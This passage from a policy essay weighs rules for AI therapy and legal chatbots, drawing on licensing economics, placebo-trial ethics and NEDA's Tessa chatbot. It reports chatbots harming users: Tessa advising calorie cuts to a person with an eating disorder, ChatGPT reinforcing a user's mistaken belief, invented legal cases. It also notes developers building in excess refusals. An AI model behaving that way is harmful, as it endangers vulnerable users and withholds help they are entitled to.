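Even a low standard does harm if clients care much less about quality. If they valued a session at $10 + $50q, a standard of 0.1 would cut the total gain from $89 to $22. A tighter standard can also raise or lower welfare in Leland's general version. Healthcare Economist notes that standards help most when buyers are sensitive to quality, demand responds little to price, and quality is cheap to provide. Medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger agreed that a standard may or may not be desirable, but he found that several of Leland's other conclusions, including that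 such markets generally supply too little quality, fail if better practitioners give up less by taking the work.

Chatbots don't leave for other jobs, but a similar process could drive out careful developers, because a company can't charge more for better testing if users don't notice the difference. A modest standard might then persuade cautious people to try a therapy app, so reach would rise with strictness before it fell. In that case the best rule would be stricter than the one the formula gives.

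Leland thought certification would probably work better than licensing. Certification shows buyers who has met a standard but lets others keep practising. California's AB 489, which limits only what chatbots claim to be, is closer to certification than the Illinois ban is. Leland also concluded that standards a profession sets for its own profit tend to be too high or too low. Bills that professional associations co-sponsored, such as California's SB 903, therefore deserve close scrutiny, although Leland's conclusion doesn't show that those associations chose the wrong standard.

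Clients whom a standard shuts out may turn to do-it-yourself remedies or the black market. If many do, licensing can lower the average quality of what people get, as Svorny (1997) points out in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*. It also hurts clients who would have chosen a cheaper, less skilled provider, whether by preference or for lack of money.

The same substitution would change the chatbot model, which assumes that people shut out by a rule go back to whatever they had before. If they each moved to an unregulated app that left them 1 point worse off than before, the best strictness with b = 2 and a = 0.1 would fall from 0.375 to 0.25. A ban would then leave each person 1 point worse off, whereas in the original model it leaves them no better or worse off.

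Svorny wrote that no study had yet tried to calculate licensing's net gain. Kleiner and Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022) did so for occupations that some US states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which suggests they saw some improvement in quality, but this offset only 80% of the higher prices. Counting workers and customers together, licensing destroyed about 12% of the value the occupations created. The result is hard to apply to Carol's therapist because, as the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* notes, the comparison reveals little about occupations such as medicine and law, which every state licenses.

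### When a safety floor makes AI less safe

The chatbot model also assumes that each unit of strictness in a rule makes the AI 4 points safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a rule makes the AI less safe. In that case, a developer builds a general-purpose model, and an app maker adapts it for one field, such as health care or law. The paper compares the developer's work to a base camp on a mountain, from which the app maker can climb higher. A regulator can set a floor, a minimum level of safety, for the model, the finished app or both.

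The simplest version of the model has one developer and one app maker. Revenue equals the safety of the finished app, which is the sum of the two companies' efforts. Each company's cost is the square of its own effort. If they split the revenue evenly, each gains half a unit of revenue from another unit of safety, so with no rule each maximizes its profit by contributing 0.25. The app's safety is then 0.5, and each company earns a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625, or 0.1875.

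Now the regulator requires finished apps to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. Apps already reach 0.5, but the rule lowers their safety to 0.49. The developer knows that the app maker can't sell anything below 0.49. If the developer does no safety work, the app maker has to supply all 0.49 itself, at a cost of 0.240, in return for 0.245 in revenue. That leaves a tiny profit, so the app maker goes ahead. The developer then collects 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it does no safety work.

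That drop is small, but under the same formulas a lower floor can cause a larger one. With a floor of 0.38, the developer again stops work and safety falls to 0.38, almost a quarter below its level with no rule. Floors under 0.375 have no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue by stopping work than it would save. Floors above 0.5 raise safety.

With floors of 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished app, each company contributes 0.5, safety doubles to 1, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. They could have agreed to this without a regulator, but the app maker would have gained by breaking the agreement. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the app maker would earn the most, 0.3125, by adding only 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125. The developer can foresee this and would contribute less from the start. The floors prevent the app maker from adding less than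 0.5, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device. They suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

A floor of 1 on the app maker alone would also bring safety to 1 in this example. The developer would contribute about 0.29 and earn 0.41. The app maker would contribute the rest and make no profit, so any further cost would drive it out of the market. At any floor above 2, both companies would drop out and there would be no app.

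Laufer and colleagues prove that some safety floor just below the unregulated level backfires under any revenue split, not just an even one, as long as neither company takes all the revenue. They extend the proof to a version in which the companies also invest in performance, provided they would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

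For lawmakers, the model's assumptions matter more than its proofs. The proofs assume one developer and one app maker, no competitors, and costs that rise with the square of effort. A developer whose model is used in thousands of products has little reason to cut its safety work because one small group of apps must meet a minimum safety standard. The model also assumes that safer apps earn more. If users can't judge safety, as in Leland's market, an unregulated developer may do no safety work, in which case a rule can't reduce it.

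Most state therapy laws bind whoever offers the therapy, usually the app maker. But a ban or a sign-off requirement doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the AI, so the result applies more directly to duties such as detecting signs of self-harm in a companion app. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that makes an app for clinical notes. If the law binds only that company, the company does more safety work, but the developer of the underlying model may do less, and the product may end up no safer.

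## Two views of the right comparison: a licensed professional or the help people actually get

The chatbot model measured each user's gain or loss against what she would have had without the AI. Many legislators and professional bodies would object to that baseline, because they think software that does a therapist's work should meet the standard a therapist has to meet, whether or not its user could ever see one. Their opponents say this compares the chatbot with help that Carol will never get. The two sides disagree partly about what the state owes people, which no study can settle, and partly about what chatbots do and what people do without them.

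### One standard for everyone

In August 2025, when Illinois banned AI therapy, Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department that enforces the ban, said that the people of the state "deserve quality healthcare from real, qualified professionals". This is partly a claim about equality, since Illinois doesn't lower its licensing standards for therapists in poor counties. On this view, if a chatbot isn't good enough for a well-insured woman in a Chicago suburb, it isn't good enough for Carol either, and she shouldn't get less protection because of where she lives.

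A licence also brings duties. In *An AI therapist can't really do therapy*, published by Psychotherapy Notes, a practising therapist points out that most states require licensed therapists to put safety ahead of confidentiality when a client is suicidal or a child is being abused. Software that doesn't legally count as a therapist may have no such duty, and the law may do little to keep its conversations confidential. So a person who accepts a lower standard can get less legal protection as well as less skilled help.

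The usual reply is that an equal standard protects Carol from a bad therapist but doesn't help her find a good one. The same blogger agrees that AI can't do what a human therapist does, but expects many clients to choose it anyway because it costs $10 an hour or less, is available at any hour and won't judge them. The American Psychological Association defines psychotherapy as a service "provided by a trained professional". By that definition a chatbot never does therapy, however much it helps, so a legislator can't use the definition to decide whether Carol is better off with one.

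Even well-funded health services don't give everyone the same treatment. *A Critical Discussion of Strategies and Ramifications of Implementing Conversational Agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes "stepped care", in which patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help, such as a self-help course, and move up if it fails. A chatbot could be one of the lower steps. But stepped care depends on patients being able to move up, and Carol can't.

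### The 1997 dispute over placebo trials

Medical researchers argued over a similar question in 1997. Three years earlier, an American trial had found that a long course of the drug AZT during pregnancy cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from 23% to 8%. The course soon became standard in rich countries. In an essay for Time, David Ho, a leading AIDS researcher, estimated that it cost about $1,000 per mother. Median health spending in sub-Saharan Africa was $14 per person in 1992.

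Researchers therefore tried a much shorter course that cost about $50. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*, about 17,000 pregnant women took part, mostly in southern Africa and Thailand, and generally received either the short course or a placebo. Researchers could not have given a placebo in the United States, where the long course was already normal care.

Both of the US-funded studies in the United States gave every woman an effective drug, but only one of the 16 studies in developing countries did. Public Citizen, an American consumer group where Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe worked, called this a "dangerous double standard" in a letter to the US health department.

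In September 1997 Lurie and Wolfe made their case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Angell (1997), one of its editors, supported them in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She pointed to the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for research on people, which promised every patient in a study the "best proven" treatment. The sponsors were replacing "best" with "local", which meant no treatment. She thought this seemingly slight change would let rich countries run studies abroad that they would forbid at home. She also thought consent was too little protection, because researchers have so much more knowledge and authority than their subjects.

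The sponsors argued that the women would not have received AZT anyway. Angell recognised this argument from the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched 412 poor black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, live with untreated syphilis, even after doctors knew that penicillin worked. The study's defenders said that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway.

Ho called the comparison "inflammatory and unfair". He wrote that African researchers had sought the American money and designed the trials around what their own clinics could deliver, and that the women had consented. About 1,000 newborns in developing countries were catching the virus every day. He cited the Ugandan doctor Edward Mbidde, who called the critics' position "ethical imperialism".

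Tuskegee also differed in that the men received worse care than was available locally, which matters for any argument that compares care with what people would actually get otherwise. *HIV Treatment-as-Prevention Research at a Crossroads* notes that no party to the later dispute defended care below the local level. By Angell's account, many of the Tuskegee men got treatment from other doctors, which the people running the study regretted, so the claim that the men would have had nothing was false for many of them.

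The scientific disagreement was about which comparison to run. In The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism*, Lurie said the useful question was whether the short course kept most of the long course's effect, which a trial could answer by comparing the two. He said nobody needed to know whether the short course was better than no treatment. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who then led the two US agencies that funded many of the trials, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* that a placebo group gives definitive answers for the place where the trial runs.

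For example, suppose a trial with no placebo group finds that 16% of babies catch the virus after the short course and 8% after the long one. If 23% of untreated mothers in that country pass on the virus, as in the American trial, the short course is well worth $50. If the untreated rate there is 17%, the short course does almost nothing. A health minister who can't afford the long course can't find out which is true without an untreated group.

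Cost was a weaker defence. The philosopher Dennis Cooley, in *Second Best*, argues that poor countries couldn't afford AZT groups, so the real choice was some drug or none. But he also reports that AZT's manufacturer had agreed to donate the drug for the trials, though it wouldn't promise enough for whole populations afterwards. So even though women outside the trials had no prospect of AZT, it could have been given to the women in them, to whom the researchers owed a duty of care.

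Cooley would allow a lower standard if a trial met three conditions. It must be likely to do more good than any alternative, including doing nothing. It must respect its subjects, which includes getting their informed consent. And it must answer a dire need, which rules out testing a whitening toothpaste this way. If legislators applied the same test to chatbots, Carol's sleepless nights might qualify as a dire need, depending on how strictly they read the term, but using a companion app for fun would not.

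Both research designs were workable. The placebo trials showed that the short course was better than nothing, while another American-sponsored study in Thailand compared courses of AZT without a placebo group. The argument about principle continued. A new paragraph in the Declaration of Helsinki restricted placebos to cases where no proven treatment exists. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* describes how other bodies, including the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, preferred to allow exceptions when a study has a sound scientific reason and meets all other standards.

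The AZT precedent counts most against people who could supply better help and don't. An insurer that offers Carol a chatbot to avoid paying for a therapist is like the trial sponsors who could have provided AZT. The official who enforces the Illinois ban is more like the health minister, because the official has no therapists to offer her.

### Errors that users can't see

One patient's account shows why advocates of a single standard distrust users' judgment. In *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, a discussion paper for the British charity Centre for Mental Health, David Gilbert describes asking ChatGPT whether cutting his dose of an anxiety medicine could be causing his symptoms. It answered that withdrawal was common even at low doses, which helped him plan a slower reduction. Over the following weeks he consulted it more and more, and it began to reinforce his belief that his eye movements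 were causing his anxiety. He felt something was wrong and sent his therapist an account of what ChatGPT had written, and the therapist told him to stop using it.

Carol has no therapist and has always had to judge advice without one. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a paper about legal help, observes that friends, family and trusted neighbours have long been the first and only source of help for many people. They can be wrong too, and the law lets them advise her about her heart or her marriage. But Carol knows how much her sister knows about hearts. She can't tell as easily when a chatbot's advice is unreliable, because it writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

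Scale makes the problem worse, because a fault in a widely used model reaches everyone who triggers it, while a careless therapist harms only the people on one caseload. A second opinion is also less useful, since two apps built on the same model will probably both miss a warning sign that a second counsellor might catch. Gilbert, citing research on bias in language models, fears that the same groups would be harmed every time, because the models pick up prejudices from their training text.

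However, the number of people harmed depends on how often the AI errs, whether or not the errors all come from one model. If a chatbot made half as many serious mistakes as the help people now get, its users would suffer half as many, even if every mistake had the same cause. A single cause is also easier to remove, because a developer can correct a model for all its users in a week, and no state could retrain every therapist that fast. But the developer must first learn of the fault, and users who have nobody to notice that they are getting worse are unlikely to report it. Someone also has to make the developer act.

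People often call chatbots "better than nothing" without having tested that claim. The National Center for State Courts, which wants looser rules, concedes that few legal AI tools have been rigorously studied and that many launched with little evidence of testing. It lists as an open question whether new tools will leave consumers worse off than they are now. A chatbot can leave someone worse off in court. A tenant who goes alone may lose, but one who cites cases a chatbot invented may lose and also face a penalty.

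Defenders of looser rules can fairly say that nobody tested the ban against a control either. Both sides need evidence from comparisons with an untreated group, the kind Varmus and Satcher defended. Many distressed people get better on their own, so a trial that compares a chatbot with a therapist can show which does more, but not how much of either group's recovery would have happened anyway. Using a waiting list as the untreated group raises fewer ethical problems than the AZT placebos did, at least when the people on it would have been waiting in any case.

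A lower standard may never rise again. Gilbert worries that self-care by chatbot will become a way to manage demand. A health service could count people as helped once they have an app, and stop looking for therapists. The history of HIV treatment is more encouraging. By 2015 the World Health Organization recommended lifelong drug treatment for every pregnant woman with HIV, in rich and poor countries alike. Years of falling prices and a great deal of foreign aid made that realistic. A standard tied to local care can also rise as that care improves. If a country adopted better HIV treatment, researchers there had to give it to their control groups as well. A rule on chatbots could likewise tighten as therapists arrive, but only if somebody keeps checking whether they have.

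### Comparing AI with the help people actually get

Kusterbeck (2025), in *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots*, quotes Amitabha Palmer, a clinical ethicist at a Texas cancer centre, who says that any decision about therapy bots raises the question "Compared to what?" For many people, Palmer says, the choice is between a bot and no help at all. Herbener and colleagues make a similar argument globally. They note that only 8% of people with depression in low-income countries, and 33% in high-income ones, receive care from an authorized mental health professional, and they doubt that one-to-one sessions with highly trained, well-paid practitioners can close a gap that large.

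The National Center for State Courts says much the same about lawyers. American civil procedure assumes a lawyer on each side, but in about three-quarters of state civil cases at least one party has none. Creditors can win as many as 95% of debt cases by default. The center calls the model of a lawyer for each side "a fiction" and argues that waiting for perfect solutions is not an option. In New York, a housing nonprofit has helped build Roxanne, a chatbot that helps tenants get repairs. A lawyer might do the job better, but few tenants who need repairs could pay for one.

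The economist Harold Demsetz made the best-known case for this way of thinking in a 1969 article, *Information and Efficiency*. He was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in invention, since inventors bear heavy risks and can't capture all the benefits, and that governments should therefore pay for more of it. Demsetz objected that Arrow had shown only that markets fall short of an ideal. To find out whether a government would do better, he argued, economists must compare two real arrangements, faults included. He called measuring a real arrangement against an ideal one the "nirvana" approach.

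Demsetz traced the habit of judging real options against an ideal to three mistakes, and a badly designed AI rule can reflect all three. The first is to assume that the alternative is better, for example that a user turned away from a chatbot will find a good therapist. The second is to treat something costly as free, for example by requiring a therapist's sign-off without counting the therapist's time. The third is to reason as if people could be different from what they are, for example by expecting someone with a racing heart at 3 a.m. to wait six hours for a helpline to open.

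His objection also applies to enthusiasts. Someone who compares actual therapists, with their fees and waiting lists, with the chatbot a developer hopes to build next year is also comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one. The comparison should include both Carol's closed waiting list and Gilbert's weeks with ChatGPT. It should also include the faults of regulators, who may lack the staff to enforce a careful rule and may be able to enforce only a simple one.

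The harm done by withholding help goes unrecorded. The lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine each involve a known company, product and family. But if a ban removes an app that would have persuaded a man to call a doctor, and he dies, no court hears about it and his family may never know the app existed. A legislator who reads the news therefore sees the harm from allowing chatbots more clearly than the harm from banning them.

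But chatbots do unrecorded harm too. Gilbert writes that nobody knows how much harm the most vulnerable users suffer. A woman who stops looking for a therapist because a chatbot soothes her each night doesn't appear in any statistics, nor does a man whose marriage fails because he confides only in an app. Unrecorded harm is a reason to collect better records on both sides, but it can't by itself justify a looser rule.

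Licensing rules also protect professionals' incomes. Until the early twentieth century, Americans without legal training could draft documents and give legal guidance as long as they stayed out of court, according to the National Center for State Courts. Bar associations then pushed for the modern restrictions, saying they would protect consumers. Today many cases of unauthorized practice begin with a lawyer's complaint about a competitor, often without the involvement of harmed customers. When North Carolina pursued LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online, LegalZoom sued the state bar under antitrust law. The two settled, and state law now lets such companies operate if, among other conditions, a local lawyer reviews their blank templates. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, holding that boards run by practising professionals are exempt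 from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises them.

A rule isn't wrong just because a profession benefits from it. Customers who can't recognize bad advice won't complain about it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the advice is good, and a lawyer may be the first to notice that a document is worthless. The National Center for State Courts acknowledges that the ban on corporations practising law was meant to keep legal services with people bound by professional ethics and away from the profit motive. AI companies have a financial interest too, so a legislator who discounts what therapists say about chatbots because of their fees should also discount what chatbot companies say.

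### Disagreements of value

Suppose a study proved that a chatbot helps people like Carol but harms people who could otherwise see a therapist. Some advocates of a single standard would still ban it in her county, because they think a state that approves second-rate care for poor people treats them as second-class citizens, even if they gain from it. Others would accept the chatbot there, which means their objection was mainly about the facts. The remaining disagreement is about whether equality requires the same rule for everyone or the same concern for how everyone ends up. A ban in a county with no therapists applies the same rule to its residents without showing the same concern for how they end up.

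People also disagree about whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If it is, the distinction doesn't favor a ban and may count against one, even though a ban would keep people from being harmed by a chatbot the state approved. A regulator who bans a chatbot actively stops a willing user from using it, while one who permits it leaves her and the company to their own choices. The distinction does matter for the company, which causes harm if its chatbot gives dangerous advice but only fails to prevent harm if the chatbot refuses to answer. This may be one reason developers build in more refusals than users with no other help would want.

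The same issue arose over a 1990s study in Baltimore, in which researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute compared cheaper, partial ways of reducing lead paint hazards in rented homes where small children lived. Maryland's highest court likened it to the Tuskegee syphilis study. The Baltimore study's defenders, whose argument *The Politics of Risk* sets out, thought the short AZT course was a closer parallel. They held that refusing to study achievable improvements harms disadvantaged people more, because it leaves them with no improvement at all.

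The last disagreement about values is whether consent counts when it is given out of need. Carol might agree to almost anything at three in the morning. Brock (2002), in *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials in Third World Countries*, considers this worry for the HIV trials and separates the charges of coercion, exploitation and injustice. He finds the charge of coercion unfounded, because an offer that leaves a woman free to refuse, and no worse off if she does, adds to her options, however few she had before.

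Exploitation is harder to dismiss, because someone can gain from a bargain and still get an unfairly small share of it. A therapy app might help Carol sleep and then sell what she said about her husband. For the trials, Brock thinks assuring participants of future care is a better answer to exploitation than promising the drug to the whole country. The counterpart for chatbots might be a duty not to abandon users. Apps close, as Woebot did, and a company that offers itself as someone's only help arguably owes that person notice and another source of help.

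Angell doubted consent for a different reason. She worried less about patients' need than about their ignorance, since they can't weigh risks that only the researchers understand. Better information would partly meet this objection, and Carol could still be in need without her consent being worthless. How much information is enough is a factual question that depends on what users understand and act on.

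### Disagreements of fact

Better evidence on how well AI performs without a professional to catch its mistakes would narrow much of the dispute. Advocates of a single standard expect AI to leave some users worse off than no help would, especially those who are psychotic, suicidal or very isolated. Their opponents expect modest gains for most users. Both could be right, since an average gain can hide serious harm to a few, so studies would need to report who gets worse and how badly.

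If a warning or a short lesson can teach users to spot a bad answer, a light rule may protect them nearly as well as a ban.

Both sides tend to be too certain about what people would do without the AI. Herbener and colleagues report that one main reason for the treatment gap, particularly in poor countries, is that many people with symptoms don't think they need care. Having a therapist nearby wouldn't change their minds. These people may use a chatbot because it takes so little effort, or they may not want that either. Others have limited help, such as a doctor they could see in four months or a cousin who once worked in a law office.

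Chatbots could lead people towards professional help or away from it. Herbener and colleagues imagine conversational software that detects unrecognized symptoms and prompts people to seek care. Gilbert fears that chatbots will keep people who need care from getting it. The effect could differ between a county with no therapists and a city where the user only has to call one.

Illinois has banned AI therapy, but none of its neighbouring states has. Comparing records from clinics and crisis lines on both sides of the border could show whether people who lost their apps went to a therapist, turned to a general assistant or stopped looking for help.

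## The view that the institution should be repaired first

A third view holds that a rule on chatbots helps cause the shortage of therapists, while both sides of the argument about baselines assume that the rule can't change it. If Carol can talk to a chatbot at three in the morning, she has less reason to call her state senator, the senator has less reason to fund a clinic, and the shortage lasts. On this view, the state should focus on clinics, legal aid offices and schools, and keep AI from permanently replacing them.

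This view seriously challenges the case for looser rules, because second-best theory assumes that the institution's failure stays the same whatever the rule is. Suppose instead that a loose rule on chatbots helps to keep the county without therapists. Each year a legislator correctly concludes that a loose rule suits the shortage, and so prolongs it. Each decision is right for that year, but after twenty years the county may be worse off than if the first legislator had refused to loosen the rule.

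AI could weaken a service if users leave and stop complaining, if managers cut staff because a cheap tool is available, or if professionals lose the easy cases that give them training and income.

### Hirschman's railway

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains how users who leave a service can weaken it. Its starting point is Nigeria's state railway, which ran badly and was losing freight to lorries. It was even losing groundnuts that had to travel some 800 miles from the north to the ports, which is business a railway should win easily. Competition should have pushed the managers to improve, but the service stayed poor.

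Hirschman observed that customers of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain to the managers or to anyone with power over them, which he called voice. Either can lead to repair, because managers have to find out why revenue is falling when customers leave, and they want complaints to stop.

Neither the loss of customers nor their complaints improved the railway. The national treasury covered its losses, so managers suffered little when customers left. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, moved to lorries first. Politicians could tolerate a bad railway because the groundnuts still reached the ports, and reforming its management would have meant a fight. Hirschman concluded that the lorries had made reform less likely.

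In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman argued that the parents who care most about the quality of public schools are often the first to move their children to private ones. Loyalty, in his account, is the attachment that makes people stay and complain for a while before they leave. He also thought complaints carry more weight when managers believe the customer could go elsewhere. So a substitute may help a service while its users only threaten to switch, but harm it once the most demanding of them have left.

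One railway is weak evidence for a general law. Hirschman had no similar Nigerian railway without competition from lorries to compare it with, and many monopolies are also run badly.

### Do people who leave stop complaining?

In 2008, households in five districts of Andhra Pradesh, India, entered a lottery for vouchers that paid for four years at a private elementary school. Davies (2023), in *The Lessons Private Schools Teach*, surveyed 1,202 of these households five years later. If leaving a public service makes people give up on politics, the winners should have been less politically active than the losers. On most measures, including voting, canvassing for a party and taking part in local affairs, the two groups differed little. The winners also had about as much contact with government officials as the losers.

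But the winners had become more willing to pay for other services that the government provides, and more in favor of private provision. People who leave a public service may keep voting but stop wanting the state to run it.

The result conflicts with earlier work that Davies reviews. People who received public services in rural Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire were more politically active, as were parents in Mali who sent their children to government schools. Those studies didn't assign the services by lottery, so the link may exist because politically active people seek out public services. The Indian study also has a gap, because general political activity isn't the same as pressing a particular school to improve.

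Since 2002 Florida has given tax credits to companies that pay for low-income children to attend private schools. The number of scholarships grew from 15,585 in the first year to 108,098 in 2017–18. Figlio, Hart and Karbownik (2023), in *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students*, followed children who stayed in public schools. They compared schools that had many private competitors nearby before the programme began with schools that had few, and tracked how the gap between them changed as the programme grew.

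By 2013–14, reading and maths scores in the more exposed schools had improved by about 14% of a standard deviation more than in the others, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 56th percentile. Suspensions and absences fell too, and poorer children gained most. Figlio and colleagues found no sign that the gains came from changes in which pupils remained, in school funding or in competition from other public schools, and they think pressure from the private schools is the most likely cause. The study only compares more and less exposed schools, so it can't show how much the programme changed Florida's schools overall.

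A Florida public school that loses pupils loses the money that comes with them, while the Nigerian railway's managers could rely on the treasury for money. Much of mental health care resembles neither. A therapist with a closed waiting list loses nothing when Carol stops calling, because somebody else will take the next free hour. Losing Carol won't make her improve her service or put her out of business.

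The effect can be worse when a service sells a substitute for itself. Many schools in developing countries offer paid tutoring to their own pupils. Jayachandran (2014), in *Incentives to teach badly*, found evidence in surveys and test scores from Nepal that teachers in these schools teach less during the regular day. This is especially likely to harm children whose parents don't buy the tutoring. An insurer that makes money from its own therapy app would have a similar reason to let the waiting list for human therapists grow.

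### The helpline that closed

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors worked with a changing group of 90 to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. After the pandemic began, calls and messages more than doubled, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. The helpline couldn't immediately answer 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply.

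The staff voted to form a union, and the vote was certified in late March 2023. On a call on 31 March, NEDA told them that it would wind down the helpline and lay them off. The board chair spoke of a "transition to Tessa", a chatbot, around 1 June. NEDA denied that the union had influenced the decision. Its managers said that volunteers had no crisis training, that new duties to report abuse and self-harm had raised its legal risk, and that its insurance premiums had gone up.

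Psychologists had used NEDA's money to build Tessa for the roughly 80% of people with eating disorders who never get formal treatment. It took users through a several-week course on body image and could only choose from replies the team had written in advance. In a small study, college students who used it worried less about their weight and shape after three and six months than a control group did. The team also published Tessa's failures, including one in which it congratulated a user who gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said Tessa wasn't meant to be the listening ear that the helpline had perhaps been.

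By then Tessa could generate new answers, a feature that Cass, the company that operated it, had added in 2022. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass says NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA says nobody told it. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks in place of chips. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. This is ordinary diet advice, but a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder. Maxwell gave NEDA screenshots of its answers, and NEDA took Tessa down less than a day later, on 30 May.

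The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had closed its helpline that month, so people who had relied on it now had neither the helpline nor the chatbot. NEDA pointed them to a screening tool and a map of other services.

CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that Tessa replaced the helpline's employees. In June 2023 NEDA's chief executive said that the decisions about the helpline and the chatbot had been separate and that people had confused them. The record of the call on 31 March makes this hard to accept, but it doesn't settle whether NEDA would have kept the helpline without Tessa. NEDA would still have faced the calls, the insurance costs and the legal risk. At the least, the chatbot let NEDA announce the closure as a change of service.

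The evidence for Tessa came from comparing it with no treatment, which was a fair test for people who had none. The comparison did not show how Tessa would do in place of a trained volunteer. A ban on AI therapy might have kept Tessa offline, but it would not have required NEDA to keep staffing its helpline.

### Cuts that came before the AI

In the US federal government, recent staff cuts mostly came before the move to AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. By October 2026 it had hired over 4,000 people, but its headcount had not changed much, and its chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of the remaining staff, according to Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. AI can't have caused cuts that were already over, but it could make them permanent, just as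 lorries let Nigerian politicians put up with a bad railway. The test will be whether the IRS rebuilds its staff if the AI disappoints.

An IT official at the Agriculture Department thinks that, because of staff cuts, it no longer has enough people to keep a human involved in what its AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A manager who cuts staff can therefore make it impossible to follow a rule that a person must sign off on what an AI does.

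Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process veterans' claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Democrats still worried about staffing, and Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some employees had seen the claims software produce incorrect information. The officials' promise will be easy to check later against the number of claims processors.

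When people can choose, they may keep using the human service. Riverside, California, put a $50,000 AI service on its 311 line for non-emergency calls, and 93% of callers chose a human, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). A council committee then met to discuss how much more work the city could give to AI. Unlike Carol at three in the morning, those callers could reach a person.

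California has also begun to protect human service directly. From January 2027, Californians will have the right to speak to a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of asking, or by appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. Such a law lets companies keep using AI but stops them from removing human agents.

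### Easy cases and scarce staff

No study has yet shown what happens to a clinic or law office when AI takes over its simplest work, but a hypothetical example shows how the change could do harm. A therapist in Carol's county might work 30 hours a week and receive $100 for each visit. A mild case takes an hour, and a severe one takes an hour and a half, including notes and calls to the hospital. With 15 mild visits and 10 severe ones, she earns $2,500 a week. If the mild cases move to chatbots and people with severe problems take their places, she can see 20 of them and earns $2,000. The county benefits at first because she handles ten more severe visits each week, but if her weekly costs, including her own pay, are $2,200, she will eventually close her practice. The insurer could prevent this by paying at least $110 for a severe visit.

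Training is also a weak point, because new therapists usually begin with milder cases and new lawyers with routine forms. If AI does that work, somebody has to pay for beginners to practise on harder cases under supervision.

The best measurement of a substitute weakening a public service comes from rural Uganda, where a large nonprofit took staff from a government program. The government had recruited unpaid volunteers to visit homes with young children or pregnant women, but could not find or keep one in every village. The nonprofit then hired paid workers to do similar visits. It entered a random selection of villages, which allowed *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) to compare them with the rest.

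In villages that had no government health worker, the nonprofit raised the share of households receiving care from any health worker by 31 percentage points. Among households with a new baby, the share that lost an infant fell by 6.8 points from 12.9%. But the chance that the local school had opened at all in the previous week fell by 5 points from a base of 89%, probably because the nonprofit gave teachers part-time jobs.

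In villages that already had a government health worker, the nonprofit hired that person about half the time. The share of households receiving care from anyone fell by 14 percentage points. Infant deaths rose where the nonprofit took the government's worker and fell where it found someone else, but this comparison is less reliable because the nonprofit didn't choose whom to hire at random. Selling soap and other goods on commission may have left the paid workers less time for health visits. In the journal version, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2024) conclude that the nonprofit displaced government care where skilled workers were scarce and added to it where they were more plentiful.

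A rule that requires human approval of AI is meant to protect patients, but it could leave the clinic they depend on without staff. If a state requires licensed therapists to approve what an AI does, AI companies have to hire therapists, and they can probably pay more than a rural clinic. An unrestricted chatbot wouldn't take staff from clinics, because it doesn't need to hire them.

### Going without help to force a repair

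A substitute can also relieve an overloaded service. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer on NEDA's helpline, wondered why NEDA couldn't have both a chatbot to screen people at any hour and a human helpline. With 46% of first contacts waiting for a reply, a chatbot that handled simple requests for information could have given volunteers more time for an 11-year-old who talked about suicide.

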